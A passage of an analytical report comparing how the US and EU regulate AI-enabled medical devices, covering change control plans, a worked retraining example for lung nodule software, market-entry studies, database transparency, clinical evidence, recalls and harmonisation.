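If a device has been updated under a plan, a company that names it as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised before any of those changes. The updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this rule, companies could compare new devices with versions the FDA had never examined.

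Acceptance criteria are harder to write for generative AI, where many different answers may be acceptable. Some developers use a second language model as a judge to score the answers. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), makers should justify their reference standards under the PCCP guidance, but the guidance sets no thresholds for validating such a judge. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI suggests that makers could benchmark modified devices again, but it does not specify what evidence is enough when an AI judge has picked the change. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each such update, documented under the PCCP's protocol.

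### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a PCCP, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share among devices authorised in 2024 alone, 28 of 168 (16.7%), and more than half of those 28 were in radiology. If both counts are right, about two-thirds of the PCCPs from 2023 to 2025 date from 2024, which seems high. The two teams may have selected devices or identified PCCPs differently.

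Dabek's team called this a "missed opportunity" and concluded that there must be unidentified barriers. One likely barrier is that a maker can plan only for changes it can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI. Another is that a plan takes time to write and may delay the first launch, while the benefits come later and only if the maker updates the model.

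The public summaries of the 43 devices were also uneven. About 90% listed the planned modifications and 83% described a protocol, but only 72% covered all four elements the researchers looked for, the other two being an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. For roughly one device in ten, a hospital could not learn from the summary what the maker was allowed to change. Among the plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, which experienced users may not reread, while 33% used messages in the software and 30% used direct correspondence.

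### The EU's exemption for planned changes

The AI Act has a similar but shorter provision. Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the maker determined it at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A model that the maker freezes and retrains once a year may not count as one that "continues to learn". This probably doesn't matter, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment.

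The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. MDCG 2025-6 calls for changes to be "clearly specified" and also "adaptable to the device's evolving nature", which are competing aims. It also calls for a description of the device's initial expected performance and of how the maker will validate and manage changes.

A planned change that satisfies Article 43(4) of the AI Act does not require a new assessment under that Act. According to MDCG, the notified body does not have to approve the change under the MDR either, because it "should not be understood as a change to the certified medical device" under section 4.10 of Annex IX.

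This result is sensible, but its legal basis is weak. MDCG's guidance is not binding, and the MDR contains no exemption for planned changes. MDCG infers one from the AI Act, even though its previous answer says that the Act's concept of substantial modification is independent. A notified body could cite the wording of section 4.10 to insist on approving a retrained model. The exemption also depends on an assessment under the AI Act, whose high-risk duties do not apply to devices until August 2028. Until then, makers have to rely on whatever their notified body will accept under the MDR. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead makers to sell a static model in Europe.

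COM(2025) 1023 would write change control plans into the MDR, and not only for AI. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) would amend section 4.9 of Annex VII so that notified bodies distinguish between changes the maker need not report, changes it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need prior approval. "Where appropriate", the notified body and the maker would also agree on a predetermined change control plan, and the maker could then make the planned changes without first informing the notified body.

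It is also very short. Unlike section 515C in the United States, section 4.9 would not prescribe the contents of a plan or expressly confine it to the existing intended purpose. The draft also leaves section 4.10 of Annex IX unchanged. The natural reading is that a notified body approves the changes when it agrees to the plan, but the legislators could easily make this explicit. Because Annex VII contains requirements for notified bodies, Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) warns that makers may not benefit until those bodies have rewritten their procedures and contracts.

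The same proposal would also move device law to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which would make the new provision more important. Article 43(4) would then no longer apply directly to devices, and manufacturers would have to rely only on the plan under the MDR.

### N90: a common outline

In August 2026 the IMDRF published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), or N90. It covers all medical device software and sets out five principles, which match those that the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued in 2023 for machine learning:

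1. **Focused and bounded.** The plan contains specific changes within the original intended purpose.
2. **Risk-based.** Risk management shapes the plan from design to implementation.
3. **Evidence-based.** The maker gathers evidence throughout the device's life that it remains safe and effective and that benefits outweigh risks.
4. **Transparent.** Users learn how the device performs before and after a change.
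5. **Total product lifecycle perspective.** The maker keeps taking account of new data and of what users report.

A plan under N90 has the same three elements as the FDA's, with slightly different names: a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. N90 gives less detail on how to change a model. Its change plan covers performance evaluation and update procedures, whereas the FDA's protocol also has separate components for data management and retraining. N90's requirements for acceptance criteria are close to the FDA's. N90 calls for criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful, and a change that fails them should not go ahead.

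N90 also advises that a company worried about delaying its launch can leave the plan out of the first submission and add the plan when it first seeks authorisation for a change.

The document does not give makers a right to use a plan anywhere. The forum warns that some jurisdictions may not accept PCCPs at all, and that some may not allow versions tailored to a single hospital or patient. Jurisdictions also differ on which changes need a new submission, which affects what belongs in a plan. A maker may therefore need two plans for one model, or one plan with parts that apply in only one market. Still, N90 could have more influence in Europe than its status suggests, because MDCG expects that future EU guidance will likely be based on the forum's work.

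### Retraining the lung nodule software

Suppose the FDA clears the nodule software for adults, with a plan that lets the maker retrain the model on new chest X-rays. The maker must test each new version on 500 nodules that played no part in training. The plan's criterion concerns sensitivity, the share of real nodules that the software finds: the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval must exceed 0.87. With a standard approximation, where *p* is the observed sensitivity and *n* the number of nodules, that bound is

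*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The first retrained model finds 455 of the 500 nodules. Its sensitivity is 0.91, with a lower bound of about 0.885, so it passes. A second model finds 435. Its observed sensitivity is exactly 0.87, but the lower bound is about 0.84, so it fails. The lower bound allows for chance in the choice of test cases, so a model must find at least 449 nodules to pass.

The plan needs a limit on false alarms as well as a criterion for sensitivity, because a model that drew boxes all over every X-ray would find nearly all the nodules but be useless. The original clearance required a test with readers, so if the maker wants to test updates on stored X-rays alone, the FDA expects it to justify the difference.

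The maker might also retrain the failed model several times and release whichever run passes. With enough attempts on the same 500 nodules, one may pass by luck. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* suggests that developers state in advance how often a run of their training procedure fails to meet its criteria. Neither the FDA nor the AI Act explicitly calls for that figure.

In the United States, the maker can release the first model without a new 510(k) if it has followed the rest of the plan. It has to record that the second model failed and keep that model off the market. In the EU, if a notified body had assessed the same plan under the AI Act, the first model would not be a substantial modification and, on MDCG's reading, would need no further approval under the MDR. The second model would fall outside the plan. Without a plan, the maker would have to take even the first model to its notified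 body if the retraining could affect safety or performance.

### Extending the software from adults to children

Now suppose the maker retrains the software on children's X-rays and wants to sell it for use in children as well. In the United States this changes the indications for use, and possibly the intended use, so the existing plan would not cover it. The maker should expect to file a new 510(k) with test results from children, even if the new model exceeds 0.87.

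In the EU, a device's intended purpose includes the patients it is for, so to extend a device to children, the maker would need its notified body's approval under the MDR and a clinical evaluation that covers children. Under the AI Act, an unplanned change of intended purpose is a substantial modification. The definition in Article 3(23) excludes planned changes, so a maker could announce the extension in its original plan, but Article 43(4) exempts changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance" and does not mention its purpose. N90 also rules out such an extension.

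The answer could be different if the original authorisation had covered patients of all ages and the maker wanted to retrain the model to work better in children. The FDA allows a plan to include retraining for a subgroup within the population already indicated, and a footnote in N90 allows something similar. However, the maker would have needed adequate evidence in children to get the original authorisation.

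## What comparative studies have found

The best-known comparison of the two markets, *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger, 2021), covers devices based on machine learning that reached either market between January 2015 and March 2020, before the MDR applied. It lists 222 devices in the United States and 240 in Europe, including 124 in both. Of those 124, 80 received their CE marking first and 44 their American authorisation. For devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway, the CE marking came a median of 137 days earlier, or 166 days after adjustment for factors such as specialty and company size.

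The authors suggested less rigorous European review as one possible reason, but said that firm conclusions would need more analysis. Kayser-Bril, in *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated*, wrote less cautiously that the study "reveals holes in the European review process". A later article, *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, objected that the comparison was out of date. The MDR took effect 14 months after the study period ended, so most of the European devices had CE markings under an older directive, which the article describes as more permissive than the FDA.

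Even under the old law, the head start is weak evidence of careless review. Of the 240 European devices, 85 were in class I, which needed no outside review. The median 510(k) review took 134 days. If a company launched a class I product in Europe and filed in the United States the same day, the delay would almost exactly match the gap in the study, however carefully notified bodies examined devices in higher classes.

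Vokinger and Gasser's legal comparison from the same year, *Regulating AI in medicine in the United States and Europe*, is also dated. It appeared when the AI Act was still a proposal and before Congress gave change control plans a statutory basis.

### Where devices arrive first

Newer counts each cover one specialty, and their results are opposite. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 AI products that analyse images of the eye, of which 35 were approved in Europe and three in the United States. The two products approved in both places reached Europe years earlier. One of them, EyeArt, got its CE marking in 2015 and its 510(k) clearance in 2020.

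In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) found 36 devices for intensive care, of which 27 were on the American market and 15 on the European. They attribute most of the difference to a later start in Europe. After one early product, authorisations resumed in 2018 in the United States and in 2021 in the EU, which matched the American number of authorisations in 2022 and 2023.

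| Study | Devices covered | US | Europe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlematter and colleagues | Machine learning, all specialties, 2015 to March 2020 | 222 | 240 | 124 |
| Ong and colleagues | Eye images | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Freyer and colleagues | Intensive care | 27 | 15 | 6 |

These totals depend partly on how each system defines a device. The European intensive care list includes two platforms with mainly administrative functions, while Freyer and colleagues note that American law excludes purely administrative tools and much clinical decision support. The American list includes two versions of the CLEWICU monitoring software and two of the Swoop portable MRI scanner. A larger count may therefore reflect a wider definition, a bigger market or more frequent updates, and it does not measure the safety of the devices.

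The clearest sign that the MDR slowed the launch of new products comes from radiology. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) recorded when 173 CE-marked products entered the European market. The number of new products rose to 44 in 2020, then fell to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. The authors attribute the fall to the MDR's stricter requirements and a saturated market that put off investors. Makers also had a reason to finish certification before the old law expired, which may have moved some launches forward into 2020. The 2022 count may also be too low, because the products came from an online register as it stood in March 2023, before any later additions of 2022 launches.

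A fall in new products also does not show that the MDR's standard of evidence is too high, because a maker with complete documentation in 2022 could still have waited months for one of the few notified bodies to take it on. To separate this wait from the review itself, researchers would need the dates of each application and certificate, but none of these studies has the application dates. The distinction matters for policy because more notified bodies would shorten the wait without changing what makers have to prove.

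### What the public can see

Researchers had to piece together all of the European counts. For the United States, Freyer and colleagues downloaded the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and searched the summaries for terms such as "sepsis". They could not do the same with EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, because it lacked comprehensive device information and statements of intended use. Instead, they checked American products against EUDAMED one by one, read 29 studies, went through 166 Google results and took each device's intended purpose from the manufacturer's website. They acknowledge that they may have missed some European devices.

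EUDAMED has improved since that search in mid-2025. In 2021, Muehlematter and colleagues expected a public version to be fully operational in 2022, but four modules became mandatory only on 28 May 2026 (MedTech Europe, *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone*, 2026). They cover companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, though only authorities can use the market surveillance module (BASG, the Austrian regulator, *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED*, 2025). Makers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on the market (DNV, *EUDAMED mandatory use*).

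Mandatory registration should close the worst gaps in EUDAMED. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 class IIb radiology products and found no EUDAMED entry for some of them, including prostate software that Siemens Healthineers had sold since 2020. However, according to MedDev Advisory, the modules for vigilance, which covers incidents after sale, and for clinical investigations are still under development. These two modules would help most in comparing safety and evidence.

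Researchers can properly study the devices sold in two markets when both regulators publish lists of them. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* matched 71 of Australia's 125 listings to FDA entries and found that the FDA had acted first on 56 of them. A similar comparison would be possible for Europe if EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, were complete.

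The FDA's public summaries are also often incomplete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found a sample size in the summaries of only 323 of 691 devices (47%), and demographic details of the test patients in 31 (4.5%). Some summaries do not even mention that a device uses AI. Muehlematter and colleagues missed a snoring analyser called SnoreSounds in their FDA search because its summary mentioned only "software", and they learned about its neural networks from a news article. Still, among the regulators Ong and colleagues examined, they found that only the FDA had published details of the pivotal trials behind an approval.

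### How strong the published evidence is

Notified bodies do not publish the clinical evidence they review, so researchers who study European products have to rely on journals. Antonissen and colleagues found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of their 173 radiology products in 2023, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. They graded the papers on a six-level scale, which runs from technical feasibility through diagnostic accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, patients and costs. Only 31% of the products had evidence above the diagnostic accuracy level. Among the newer papers, 45% were independent of the vendor and 16% were prospective, both slightly lower shares than among the earlier papers.

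The evidence for eye products looks similar. Seven of the 36 products had no published evidence of performance. The other 29 had 131 studies between them, of which 11 tested the software in a setting where it affected patients' care, and one of those 11 was a randomised trial. Patients' ethnicity was available for only about a fifth of the datasets.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports on a May 2026 review of software that analyses CT scans, similar to the lung nodule example. Most products could detect and measure standard nodules, but high-level clinical evidence was scarce, which makes it hard to include the software in screening guidelines or get it reimbursed.

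*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices on the FDA's list. Public information showed a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and none for 218, and was unclear for 180. The 56% is not comparable with the European 66%, because the American figure counts studies that makers reported in connection with an authorisation, while the European figure counts journal papers, many of which appeared after launch. When a European product has no papers, outsiders cannot tell whether the clinical evaluation in its notified body's files is extensive or thin.

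### Recalls and safety notices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to the agency's recall database and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, most for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation and 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies.

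Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw numbers. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. Most of that difference disappeared in a model that took other features into account. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

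Hardware probably explains part of this. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with a machine, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software, and this was the strongest association in the model. Lee and colleagues adjusted for specialty, year and type of company but not for hardware. If scanners and monitors are both more likely to be recalled and less likely to have a clinical study, some of the apparent benefit of clinical validation may be due to the lower recall rate of stand-alone software.

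Europe has no equivalent study. Its closest equivalent to a recall database is field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about corrective actions, but these are scattered across national websites. Ren and colleagues used a tool that gathers notices from 18 countries, including Switzerland and the UK, and found 179 separate notices about 39 of their 903 devices. Devices that appeared in the European notices but not in the FDA's database of adverse events had about four times the US recall risk of devices that appeared in neither.

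European notices might therefore help American regulators spot problems, although a notice and a recall may be two reports of the same fault. The study cannot show how often AI-enabled devices fail in Europe, because it excluded products sold only there. Even with complete data, a low recall rate could mean that devices are safe or that faults go undetected. Staff would notice a broken scanner but might not notice a program missing five more tumours in every hundred than it should.

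### What the researchers recommend

Lee and colleagues want the FDA to require prospective testing or to issue clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Expiring clearances are easier to defend on the evidence so far, because they would catch early failures without holding back every product for a trial. The case for requiring trials of every product is also weaker if hardware faults cause many of the recalls. The rejected petition on radiology software, by contrast, asked for less review before sale.

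A European research consortium (Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each AI-enabled device to determine how much clinical evidence it needs before approval. The score would be based on the clinical basis for the device's output, its technical performance and its clinical performance. A high score would call for extensive clinical investigation before approval, while a low score would allow less, with more evidence gathered after sale. This approach, like a similar one in the FDA's paper on generative AI, depends on surveillance after sale. EUDAMED's module for such surveillance is still unfinished.

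Muehlematter and colleagues asked for a public European database and fuller FDA summaries, and later authors have mostly repeated the request. Ren and colleagues also ask for a unified surveillance framework. Freyer and colleagues focus more on whether patients benefit, and call for trials in working hospitals because authorisation does not prove that anyone acts on a device's predictions.

### How far harmonisation reaches practice

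The IMDRF (2026) published its latest implementation report on 1 September. In it, each member says whether it has implemented the forum's documents fully, partly or not at all. Of 35 documents, the EU reports implementing 30 fully and two partly, and not implementing three. The United States reports implementing 21 fully and 14 partly.

| IMDRF document | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| Key definitions for stand-alone software (N10) | Implemented | Implemented |
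| Risk categories for stand-alone software (N12) | Implemented | Partly |
| Clinical evaluation of stand-alone software (N41) | Implemented | Implemented |
| Essential principles of safety and performance (N47) | Implemented | Partly |
| Machine learning terms (N67) | Implemented | Implemented |
| Good Machine Learning Practice (N88) | Implemented | Implemented |
| Software bill of materials for cybersecurity (N73) | Partly | Implemented |
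| Common table of contents for submissions (N9) | Not implemented | Implemented |

By their own reports, the EU and the United States agree fully about AI, since both list N67 and N88 as implemented. N90, the document on change control plans, is too recent to be included, and the forum gives members at least a year to implement a new document.

The entries deserve some scepticism because nobody checks them. The United States still lists N41 as implemented, although the FDA has withdrawn the guidance that adopted it. The EU reports that it has fully implemented N12's risk categories, but the Commission is only now trying to write a similar scheme into Rule 11.

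The last row may be the most practical for a manufacturer. N9 sets out a common structure for the file that goes to a regulator. The United States has implemented it but the EU has not, so a company that has organised its evidence for the FDA under the forum's headings may have to rearrange it for its notified body.
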